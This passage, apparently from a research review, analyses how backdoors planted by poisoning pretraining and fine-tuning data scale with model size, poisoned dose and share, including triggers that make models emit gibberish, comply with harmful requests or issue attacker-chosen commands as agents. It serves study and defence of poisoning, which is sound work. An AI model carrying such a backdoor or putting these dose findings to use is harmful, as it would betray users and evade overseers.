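Suppose a researcher trains a 1B model on 20 billion tokens and a 10B model on 200 billion, each at three doses with four seeds per dose. Suppose also that the rates from runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so each four-run average has a standard error of 6 points.

| Model | Special tokens | Share | Backdoor rate |
|---|---|---|---|
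| 1B | 20,000 | 0.0001% | 18% |
| 1B | 200,000 | 0.001% | 46% |
| 1B | 2 million | 0.01% | 58% |
| 10B | 63,000 | 0.00003% | 24% |
| 10B | 630,000 | 0.0003% | 50% |
| 10B | 6.3 million | 0.003% | 76% |

On a logarithmic dose axis, the 10B model with 630,000 special tokens sits halfway between the 1B models with 200,000 and 2 million, whose rates are 46% and 58%. The prediction is therefore 52%, a gap of 2 percentage points from the measured 50%. On the share axis, the same model sits halfway between the 1B models with 20,000 and 200,000 special tokens, so the prediction is 32% and the gap is 18 percentage points. Here are all the predictions and gaps, with a dash for any model that doesn't have models of the other size on both sides.

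| Point | Measured | Predicted by dose | Gap | Predicted by share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 20,000 | 18 | – | – | 37 | −19 |
| 1B, 200,000 | 46 | 37 | 9 | 63 | −17 |
| 1B, 2 million | 58 | 63 | −5 | – | – |
| 10B, 63,000 | 24 | 32 | −8 | – | – |
| 10B, 630,000 | 50 | 52 | −2 | 32 | 18 |
| 10B, 6.3 million | 76 | – | – | 52 | 24 |

Each measured average has a variance of 36. Each prediction is the mean of two such averages, so its variance is 18 and the denominator is always 54. The mean squared gap is 43.5 on the dose axis and 387.5 on the share axis, which gives scores of 0.81 and 7.2. Dose per parameter would also score 7.2, because it is aliased with share when both models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

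The two axes keep different points, which could distort the comparison. Using only the two cells that both axes keep, the scores are 0.79 and 5.7, so the mismatch makes little difference here.

A score of 0.81 isn't better than one of 1.1, because with so few points, seed noise gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.9 even if the true curves coincide exactly. A score near 1 is also weak evidence when seed variance is large, because any axis then looks acceptable. If the curves are really 20 points apart on the share axis, the expected score on that axis is about 8 with four seeds per cell and about 31 with sixteen, while the expected score on the dose axis stays near 1. Reporting the gap in the original units also helps. The typical gap is 6.6 points on the dose axis and 19.7 on the share axis, compared with about 7.3 from noise alone.

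The score measures vertical gaps between curves. *A violation of universality in anomalous Fourier's law* (2015) measures horizontal gaps instead, because its rescaling affects only the horizontal axis. Horizontal gaps suit a dose axis, where they are ratios of required doses, but they become unreliable where the curves are nearly flat.

### Is the difference between the scores real?

The scores of 7.2 and 0.81 depend on the same 24 runs, and the bootstrap estimates how much the difference between them might have changed with other seeds. For each cell, the researcher draws four runs at random from its four, allowing repeats. If the 1B runs with 200,000 special tokens had rates of 32%, 42%, 50% and 60%, one draw might be 32%, 32%, 50% and 60%, and the cell's average would fall from 46% to 43.5%. The researcher redraws every cell, recomputes both scores and their difference, and repeats this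 a few thousand times. The denominator should stay fixed, because a variance estimated from four redrawn runs is very noisy.

In this example the difference of 6.4 has a standard deviation of about 4, and share scores better than dose in roughly 5% of the redraws. Redrawing from only four runs understates the variance of their average by a quarter, and correcting for that raises the 5% to about 8%. The evidence therefore favours dose, but less strongly than one might infer from the ninefold ratio of scores, and it would be worth running more seeds before anyone relies on this result.

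The bootstrap should redraw whole runs. Ten checkpoints from one run share that run's random variation, so treating them as independent results would make the difference between the two scores look far more certain than it is. *Nontrivial maturation metastate-average state in a one-dimensional long-range Ising spin glass* (2021) warns that the score itself can also fall far below 1 when the data points are highly correlated. The bootstrap is better suited to the difference than to either score alone, because redrawing adds noise to points that are already noisy. Here the added noise raises both scores by about 0.75 on average, and this increase cancels in the subtraction.

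### Collapses of ordinary loss curves

The most developed use of collapse in machine learning concerns training loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters on images turned into pixel sequences and on records of chess games. For each run they computed

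ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀),

where x is the fraction of the run's compute spent so far, L(x) the loss at that point, and L₀ an estimate of the loss that no amount of training removes. Both axes therefore end at 1 for every model, and the curves for different sizes turned out to be nearly identical in between.

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose the loss is L₀ + t^(−μ) + N^(−ν) after t tokens, ignoring constant multipliers. If the length of training grows with model size so that, at the end of every run, the token term is the same multiple r of the size term, then N^(−ν) is a common factor above and below the line and cancels. What remains is

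ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1),

which doesn't contain model size at all. Compute-optimal training lengths satisfy this condition, and so does any constant multiple of them.

Qiu and colleagues measured how tight the collapse was by comparing the relative variation of the rescaled curves, across sizes and seeds, with that of a single size's unscaled curve across seeds, after subtracting L₀ from the unscaled curve. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. With a learning rate that decayed to zero, the rescaled curves varied less than the unscaled curve for up to the last half of training, a result they call supercollapse.

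Rescaled loss curves from different models can agree more closely than unrescaled curves from repeated runs of the same model. A run with an unluckily high loss late in training usually still has a high loss at the end, so dividing the curve by its own final value cancels much of the bad luck. Dividing by the average final loss for that size instead would remove this advantage. The two spreads are therefore not quite comparable, because the spread between repeated runs still contains noise that rescaling removes from the other. To test for a difference between sizes, a researcher should use the seed variance of the rescaled curves.

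The collapse was sensitive to how the experimenters scaled the training settings. In the chess experiment, the compute-optimal number of tokens grew as model size to the power 1.02. When they used an exponent of 1.2 instead, the curves of the larger models shifted downward. In a separate experiment on simple feed-forward networks, they used the same learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it. The rescaled curves no longer collapsed, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical.

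#### Practical training recipes

These models were small, and developers of real language models change depth, batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) along with width. Bergsma and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, found that the collapse survives this under the matching conditions described earlier. They express the optimizer's averaging span, one of those conditions, as a fraction of the run:

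τ = B / (η·λ·D),

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, and B and D the batch size and training tokens as before. They varied η, λ and B separately in a 610-million-parameter model. Whichever they changed, the rescaled loss curve had nearly the same shape whenever τ was the same. This is close to what a safety researcher hopes to find, because three settings that looked like separate influences on the curve acted through one quantity.

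Bergsma and colleagues then trained models from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves collapsed tightly at 80. At 20 they deviated slightly early in training, which the researchers attribute to differences in how long the learning rate took to warm up. At 234 the larger models deviated from the common curve late in training. The numerical fault in the 1.8-billion-parameter run was visible as a deviation from the common curve at about 60% of training, whereas the raw loss rose visibly only after 90%.

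The final loss isn't known while a run is in progress, so it can't be used as the divisor for monitoring. The divisor was instead chosen to best align the unfinished curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. The curves agree within that stretch partly because they were fitted to, so only later departures are informative.

#### Image diffusion

Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, repeated the test on text-to-image diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. They trained models with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, using four seeds per size and a constant learning rate. The variation between rescaled curves fell to the noise floor within the first 15% of training and stayed at or below it. They had to smooth the raw values with a moving average because the values were so noisy.

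The result supports the idea that loss curves keep their shape in a quite different kind of model, but only over a fourfold range of sizes. Chickering and colleagues conclude that their models are compute-optimal or nearly so, but the collapse alone doesn't show this, because curves also collapse when every model trains for the same multiple of its optimal length. Bergsma and colleagues found a tight collapse at 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual optimum for language models. It's also unclear whether the horizontal axis should be fraction of training or number of steps, because the two are aliased in these runs. The batch size doubled whenever the parameter count doubled, so at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters every model took about the same number of steps.

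### Curves that coincide for the wrong reason

Rescaling can force curves together. In the work of Qiu and colleagues, the variation between curves is zero at the end of training by definition. They also prove that the rescaled curves have the same slope at the compute-optimal point if the best loss attainable at each compute budget follows a power law and the learning rate hasn't reached zero before that point. Agreement near the end is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the rescaling and the power law. Dividing each model's backdoor rate by its final rate would be a similar mistake. A model whose rate climbs steadily to 40% and one whose rate climbs steadily to 80% would then have identical curves, which would hide the difference that matters for safety.

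This kind of agreement can be a loose test. Chickering and colleagues excluded the smallest diffusion model from their main scaling-law fit as a clear outlier, yet it is one of the three models whose rescaled curves collapse.

Points at the floor or ceiling can cause another kind of false collapse. A backdoor that never fires at very low doses and always fires at very high ones gives the same 0% and 100% at all sizes, whichever quantity is on the axis. Including these points lowers the score. If the researcher in the worked example added 20 saturated points with no gap and kept the same denominator, the score for share would drop from 7.2 to 1.2. The score should cover only the range where the effect is changing, and the researcher should choose that range in advance.

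The curves for different model sizes can overlap too little to test whether they collapse. If the 1B runs cover shares from 0.001% to 0.01% and the 10B runs start at 0.008%, a smooth curve could pass through both sets even though they overlap only between 0.008% and 0.01%. The score is best reported with the number of points kept and the part of the axis they cover.

Free parameters can make curves collapse too easily, and this is hard to notice. A researcher who can slide each size's curve sideways can align almost any set of curves with similar shapes, but on an axis that nobody could have predicted. Fitted exponents are a milder version of this problem, since plotting the effect against k/(N^b D^a) with the best a and b will always score at least as well on the same points as plotting it against dose alone. *Quantum conditional mutual information as a probe of measurement-induced entanglement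 phase transitions* (2025) notes that such fits depend on the starting values and on which data are included. It repeats the fits while dropping the smallest systems to see where the estimates settle. Another check is to fit the exponents on the smaller models, freeze them, and score only the predictions for the largest.

The offset in the loss formula is also a free parameter. Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting the estimated L₀, while Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by subtracting nothing.

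A logarithmic axis can also make a gap look negligible. On a dose axis that spans five powers of ten, two curves whose required doses differ by a factor of two are only 6% of the width apart, yet that difference could matter a lot to someone setting a limit on contamination. The vertical axis has a similar problem. *SOC computer simulations* (2013), a chapter on physical models of avalanches, points out that multiplying the height of every curve by the same function of the rescaled horizontal variable preserves the collapse, but some choices of function stretch the vertical axis over many more powers of ten and blur the details. Computing the score from the rates themselves avoids both problems.

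### Curves that separate for the wrong reason

Curves may fail to collapse because the larger models are badly tuned, even if size has no effect of its own. A 10B model trained with an unsuitable learning rate may learn the backdoor more slowly than a well-tuned one, which would put its curve below the 1B curve on a dose axis even if dose governs the effect. Ordinary loss curves can help detect this problem. If they don't collapse for models with the same tokens per parameter, schedule and τ, the training recipe should be checked before the backdoor results are interpreted. This check only works among runs with the same tokens per parameter, because runs at other ratios in a crossed design should have differently shaped loss curves even when they are well tuned.

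The smallest models may also follow different rules, as they did for Houdayer and Hartmann. Excluding them can be legitimate, but it is another choice that can produce a false collapse, so the score with them included should also be reported.

Curves can fail to collapse because the test assumes the wrong form of rescaling. Bhattacharjee and Seno mention a magnetic model whose specific heat collapses well when rescaled with logarithms of size, but not with powers of size. A required dose that grew with the logarithm of model size would likewise fail a test that allowed only power laws.

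An outcome metric with a threshold can make curves that collapse perfectly appear not to. Suppose the true backdoor rate depends only on dose, and at the six doses of the worked example it is 20%, 40% and 60% for the 1B model and 30%, 50% and 70% for the 10B model. These rates lie on one straight line, so all the gaps are zero. If the researcher records only whether the rate exceeds 45%, the 1B results become no, no, yes and the 10B results become no, yes, yes. With no coded as 0 and yes as 1, two of the four predictions on the dose axis are wrong by 0.5. If every seed gives the same result, the seed variance is zero and the score is infinite. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the underlying rate, or the probability that the model assigns to the backdoor response, and applying the threshold afterwards.

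### Loss can collapse when the safety effect does not

None of these studies of loss curves measured a safety effect, and a collapse in loss curves is little evidence of a collapse in safety-effect curves, or vice versa. In the earlier example, the 1B and 10B models have equal shares of special text, so halfway through training the smaller has seen 100,000 special tokens and the larger 1 million. Their rescaled loss curves could coincide throughout training while their backdoor rates differ throughout because of the difference in dose. Conversely, backdoor rates might fall on one curve when plotted against dose, even if the runs' loss curves have different shapes because their token ratios differ.

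Even ordinary measures of quality can diverge from training loss. When Bergsma and colleagues trained models at 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss improved more than expected late in the run, but their loss on held-out text stayed in line with that of the smaller models. They caution that if the data changes late in training, a collapse in training loss may not reflect how the models behave in use. Chickering and colleagues found that the best balance between model size and data depends on the measure. By two standard scores of image quality, data should grow faster than parameters, while the reverse holds for a score of how well the image matches the text prompt. A backdoor rate or a fall in true reward is at least as far removed from training loss as these measures, so each needs its own curves, seeds and score.

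## Pretraining experiments on the number and share of poisoned documents

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison the pretraining of fairly large language models, and they measured the poison as a share of the training set. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in each run. They argued that a real attacker could poison that much. By an earlier estimate, an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia in time for a published snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus, so an attacker could poison about 0.27% of the training data through Wikipedia alone.

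Three of the four attacks used a trigger phrase to make the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a particular product or a false fact. After pretraining, each model went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers) to become a chatbot. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect afterwards.

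### Equal shares on equal corpora

All five models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.1% was a dose of 100 million tokens at every size. Dose and share were aliased, and the main experiment could only compare model sizes. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that made them repeat their prompt, but Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size for the other three attacks. They suspected that their models might not have trained for long enough. The larger models were also trained much less thoroughly for their size, with about 14 tokens per parameter for the 7B model and about 166 for the 604M model.

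The gibberish attack was also tested at shares lowered in tenfold steps to 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. In these runs, 0.001% is 1 million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000, so the threshold could equally well be described as a number of poisoned tokens between 100,000 and 1 million.

In the formula for the required dose, k* = c·N^b·D^a, these runs can only help estimate b, because D never changes. They constrain b only weakly, because if the threshold lay in the same tenfold interval at every size, b could be anywhere between about −0.94 and 0.94. The design also had essentially no repeated seeds. The 105 checkpoints that the researchers planned to release cover seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages, which leaves one run per cell.

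### Equal doses on growing corpora

Souly and colleagues used the same gibberish attack and trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, so the training set grew with the model. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and token count, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated each setup with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

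The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table lists the number of training tokens in each combination and the share that 250 poisoned documents make up.

| Model | Half | 20 tokens per parameter | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6 billion (0.0070%) | 12 billion (0.0035%) | 24 billion (0.0018%) |
| 2B | 20 billion (0.0021%) | 40 billion (0.0011%) | 80 billion (0.0005%) |
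| 7B | – | 140 billion (0.0003%) | – |
| 13B | – | 260 billion (0.00016%) | – |

The researchers measured how much perplexity rose when the trigger followed an ordinary prompt. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point. Every model finished with a rise of more than 200 with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

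The runs at 20 tokens per parameter rule out two candidates, the share of poisoned documents and the dose per parameter. If either governed the effect, the 13B model would need about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the 600M model in these runs. The 600M model needed more than 100, so the 13B model would have needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough.

Ruling out a mixture of influences is harder. The required dose is between 100 and 250 documents in every cell, so it can't differ between any two cells by more than a factor of 2.5. Over a 22-fold range of sizes, this limits a + b to between about −0.3 and 0.3. Only the half and double cells constrain a separately, and they span a factor of 4 in tokens, so a could be between about −0.66 and 0.66.

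For example, suppose that a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so clean text dilutes the poison but larger models need fewer poisoned documents, which offsets the dilution. The 600M model might then need 110 poisoned documents with half the usual tokens, 156 with the usual number and 220 with double. In all three cases, the attack would fail with 100 documents and succeed with 250, as observed.

The training curves are better evidence than the final successes and failures. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors took hold at similar points in training for all model sizes and amounts of clean data. The agreement was closest with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges over the three seeds overlapped for all the runs. Among runs with the same total dose, however, the number of poisoned documents seen is confounded with the fraction of training completed, since every model has seen half its poison halfway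 through. Comparing different doses separates the two, because a model given 500 poisoned documents has seen 250 by the halfway point, while a model given 250 reaches that number only at the end. The researchers plotted both sets of runs against the number of poisoned documents seen and concluded that this number determines success.

They judged the agreement by eye and did not estimate a or b for these runs, though their data would allow it. For each run, they could record how many poisoned documents the model had seen when the rise in perplexity first passed 50, and fit the k* formula to those numbers.

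#### The missing cells at 7B and 13B

All the 7B and 13B models in this experiment trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the claim that the amount of clean text hardly matters at those sizes is inferred from the two smaller sizes. This inference becomes important for a 13B model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, ten times as many as in the experiment. The required number of poisoned documents would stay the same if a = 0, but would roughly triple if a = 0.5.

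Souly and colleagues note that their result fits earlier work in which larger models were easier to poison, if extra clean text weakens the poison at least slightly. Larger models' greater susceptibility would then offset the effect of the extra clean text.

A smaller experiment partly fills the gap. It used the 6.9B model from Pythia, an open family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers resumed training from three checkpoints, taken after roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens, using batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. These examples trained a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. At the same learning rate, the backdoor reached a high success rate after four poisoned batches from all three checkpoints, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

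In this test, all the clean text came before the poison. The test therefore shows that a well-trained 6.9B model is no harder to poison than a less trained one, but not how much clean text weakens the backdoor when it is mixed with the poison or comes later. The measurements were also coarse because each batch contained 1,024 examples. An automated search for a formula that fits the Pythia results found one with no term for dataset size, although the researchers warn that small changes to the data can lead this method to a different formula.

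### Density and frequency within batches

The Pythia model also served for a more direct comparison of dose and share. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and varied two factors. One was the density of the poison within a poisoned batch, at 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples. The other was the frequency of poisoned batches, which came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. (The paper gives the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. It also puts the overall share of poison at 0.1% to 5%, whereas the listed settings imply 2% to 50%.)

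At a given density, the frequency of poisoned batches did not affect the success rate after a given number of poisoned examples. A model that trained on four clean batches after each poisoned one needed no more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate than a model that saw poison at every step. The share of poisoned examples differed fivefold between those two runs, so this is good evidence that share does not govern the success rate.

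However, it doesn't isolate the effect of dose, because at a fixed density the number of poisoned examples is proportional to the number of poisoned updates (training steps whose batch contains some poison). Only changing the density separates the two. Here are two of the mixtures after 50 steps.

| Mixture | Share | Poisoned examples | Poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every batch | 10% | 5,120 | 50 |
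| 50% of every fifth batch | 10% | 5,120 | 10 |

Share, dose and total steps all match, so any difference in success rate must come from how the poisoned examples are distributed across batches. Success rates did differ. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned examples but slightly fewer steps to learn the backdoor. The curves don't all line up exactly when plotted against either the number of examples or the number of updates.

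Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on the poison, and that packing the same number of poisoned examples into fewer batches gives it fewer of those steps. They don't expect this to matter for realistic attacks, in which poisoned documents are rare. The highest concentration in their own pretraining runs was 500 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens, or one per 12 million. Almost every poisoned document was therefore the only one in its batch, so the number of documents was aliased with the number of poisoned updates in all 72 models.

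### Critical batch size

In ordinary training, the governing quantity changes from tokens to steps as the batch size grows, and this change is well studied. At each step, the optimizer uses one batch to estimate how to change the parameters. When the batch is small, random differences between examples dominate the estimate. Doubling the batch then makes each step about twice as useful, so the model needs about half as many steps and the same number of examples. Once the batch is very large, the estimate is already accurate, and doubling the batch uses twice as many examples without reducing the number of steps.

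McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the transition:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

Here S is the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance, while S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers that could reach it with the best batch size for each purpose. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E = B·S, the formula can be rewritten as

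S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit).

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. If reaching a certain loss requires at least 1,000 steps and at least 1 billion tokens, the critical batch size is 1 million tokens.

| Batch size | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million tokens | 11,000 | 1.1 billion |
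| 1 million tokens | 2,000 | 2 billion |
| 10 million tokens | 1,100 | 11 billion |

The curves coincide when plotted against tokens for batches smaller than 0.1 million tokens, and when plotted against steps for batches larger than 10 million. A researcher who tested only one of these ranges would reach a conclusion that is correct for that range but not for the other.

The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, but McCandlish and colleagues found that it fit most of their training runs very well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for agents that play the video game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold over a training run. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the pattern on 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm,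 training 168,160 models in all. In every combination, increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of training steps needed in proportion, then by less, and finally not at all. The batch size at which the reduction stopped varied widely. Both groups tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size.

#### Applying the formula to poison

The Pythia batches held about 2.1 million tokens, which is not especially large for ordinary text. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* fitted a law for the critical batch size, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) quotes as 22.91·D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. The Pythia model had seen 149 billion tokens by the halfway checkpoint, which gives a critical batch size of about 4.1 million tokens.

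The backdoor could have its own, much smaller critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues expect the critical size to be larger when individual examples have less in common. Poisoned examples all teach the same response to the same trigger, so a few of them may be enough to estimate the direction of the update, and the rest of the batch would add little.

Let m be the number of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch and suppose, for illustration, that the critical number is 50. At 10% density, m is about 102, and the formula gives 3.0 times the minimum number of examples and 1.5 times the minimum number of updates. At 50% density, m is 512, and these multiples become 11.2 and 1.1. The denser mixture would therefore need 3.7 times as many poisoned examples but about a quarter fewer updates. Both changes are in the direction that Souly and colleagues observed.

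A match in direction is weak support, because other explanations also predict it. Raising the density increases both the number of poisoned examples in a batch and their share of the batch, and that share affects how strongly they influence each update. The researchers also used the same learning rate for all densities, whereas the batch-size studies tuned it each time.

Lower densities would provide a sharper test. With 1 or 10 poisoned examples per batch instead of 102, the trade-off formula predicts that the total number required levels off near its minimum. If the number of updates alone governed success, the total would keep falling tenfold with every tenfold cut in density. A second experiment could compare 102 poisoned examples in batches of 1,024 and 4,096, which changes their fraction of the batch but not their number. The learning rate would need tuning at both batch sizes. Repeating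 the test on a smaller model would then show whether the critical number depends on model size, which matters if dense poisoning of a small model is to be used as a lower-compute substitute for a long pretraining run.

### A backdoor that strengthens with size

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a large effect of model size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100-billion-token corpus, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen when a trigger appeared in its input.

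They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. The table shows results for one of their two trigger types, averaged over three seeds, with the lowest and highest seed results in brackets.

| Stage | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0% (3.0–11.7) | 2.9% (1.8–4.8) | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) |
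| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) |
| Preference training | 15.4% (0.3–29.3) | 56.0% (29.6–85.4) | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |

The final averages rise steeply with model size, as do the single-attempt rates, which were 0.7% at 0.6B, 10.9% at 1.7B and 50.9% at 4B. Results vary so much between seeds that the final ranges for 0.6B and 1.7B overlap, but the 4B model's lowest seed is above the highest seed of either smaller model. With the other trigger type, the final averages were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, and the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlapped.

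Dose, share, total tokens and batch size were the same in all three models. If dose alone governed this outcome, the models should have had equal success rates, and they clearly didn't. But the result is compatible with the flat line that Souly and colleagues found, because their larger models also trained on more clean text. b could be negative in both experiments, with a positive a offsetting it in theirs. Alternatively, the two backdoors may scale differently, since one is a collapse into gibberish measured during pretraining and the other is a specific action measured after three further stages of training.

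At 100 billion tokens, the models had been trained on about 167, 59 and 25 tokens per parameter, so they were at different points in their development. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text at four model sizes, and found that the slope and intercept of the fitted curves changed during training. A comparison of sizes can therefore depend on the point in training at which it is made. Hu and colleagues also used the same peak learning rate at every size, which may have suited some models better than others.

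#### Lower doses and matched corpora

In most of the lower-dose runs in the appendix, each model's training set was proportional to its size, at roughly 25 tokens per parameter. Together with one run from a separate series on the 4B model, these runs allow a comparison at an equal dose of 50,000 poisoned documents for the weaker of the two trigger types.

| Model | Training tokens | Share | Final success |
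|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The numbers in the three rows fit none of the following patterns. The effect would be equal in all rows if dose governed it, fall from top to bottom if share governed it, and rise if a benefit from size outweighed any dilution.

Seed noise is the most likely explanation, because each row is a single run. In the main experiment, the 1.7B model received about ten times as many poisoned documents at four times the share, and its three seeds finished between 0.3% and 9.4%. The 20.8% is higher than all three, and it is hard to see why a smaller and more dilute dose should work better. The 4B model also gave an odd result when Hu and colleagues lowered its dose on the fixed corpus. Success fell from 20.0% with the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 documents, then rose to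 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute this to noise. Their statement that success rises with size in every configuration therefore applies to the runs at 0.1%, and the lower doses can't confirm it.

With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command in any of the five combinations of size and trigger tested. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 250 documents suffice for the gibberish backdoor, which covered only one behaviour and one kind of document. Judging by the stated shares, the documents here averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the earlier total. The closest match in tokens is 2,500 documents, and even then the agents issued the command at most 1.4% of the time. Either the behaviour is harder to learn, or post-training removed much of what the models had learned.

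### Learning the behaviour or keeping it

A larger model could have a stronger backdoor because it learned more from the poison during pretraining, or because it lost less during post-training. Hu and colleagues favour the second explanation, hypothesizing that larger models better retain a rare association through the later stages.

The difference between sizes was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the last two stages contributed very little to it. In their table of stages, between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the 0.6B model's average went from 14.2% to 13.1%, the 1.7B model's from 55.9% to 51.9%, and the 4B model's from 92.0% to 92.7%. All three models kept more than nine tenths of the effect.

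We can't tell from the scores before fine-tuning where the result came from. A freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format of the test, so a low score may mean that the model didn't learn the backdoor or that the test failed to bring it out. Supervised fine-tuning taught the format but may also have erased part of the backdoor, so the scores after fine-tuning could reflect both changes.

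*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite relationship with size, with larger models keeping less of the effect after fine-tuning. The poison made models prefer one named entity over another, without a trigger. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the 65M model kept about 40% of the effect (7.4 of 18.6 percentage points), while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in behaviour, size range and post-training, so they don't directly conflict. One possible reason for the difference is that clean post-training data rarely contains a trigger and so does little to correct a triggered response, while a general preference may affect many ordinary answers.

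How long a backdoor survives can also vary among models that learned it equally well. In the Pythia experiments, several mixtures of density and frequency all produced a success rate of nearly 100%, but the backdoors faded at different speeds when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single persistence score could not have ranked them. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared.

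A crossed design could separate how well a model learns a backdoor from how well the backdoor survives post-training. The researcher would first measure the backdoor's strength in each base model, using a format the model knows from pretraining, for example by the probability it gives to the backdoor response after the trigger. They would then choose doses that make the backdoor equally strong in the small and large base models, and give them all the same post-training. If the larger model still finished with a higher success rate, size would have helped the backdoor survive. If the success rates were equal, the larger model's earlier advantage would have come from learning.

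This comparison would need more seeds than any of these experiments used. The three 1.7B seeds average 51.9% with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 17 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take about nine seeds in that cell.

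## Fine-tuning experiments that vary examples, clean data and learning rate

Fine-tuning takes minutes or hours, while pretraining takes weeks, so researchers can run many more cells. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed about 25 minutes on four GPUs to fine-tune a 4B model on their full dataset. Even if every run had taken that long, their 161-run sweep would have finished in under three days. Grids like this measure the effect of clean data much more precisely than the pretraining runs did. They also show the effect of the learning rate, which the pretraining studies mostly held fixed.

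### A hundredfold range of clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each dataset included poisoned examples that trained the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The researchers shuffled these among the clean examples, made one pass through the data at a constant learning rate, and reported the median of five runs for each combination of poisoned-example count and dataset size. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, which hardly changed when the clean data increased a hundredfold.

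GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. One backdoor again made the model comply with harmful requests, and another switched its answers from English to German. In the language-switching runs, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If the poisoned share of the data governed the effect, the largest dataset would have needed a hundred times as many poisoned examples as the smallest. Each of these results comes from only one to three runs.

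The required dose k* varied by at most a factor of 1.8 while D, now counted in examples, varied by a factor of 100. In the formula k* = c·N^b·D^a, that puts a between about −0.13 and 0.13, compared with −0.66 to 0.66 from the pretraining runs.

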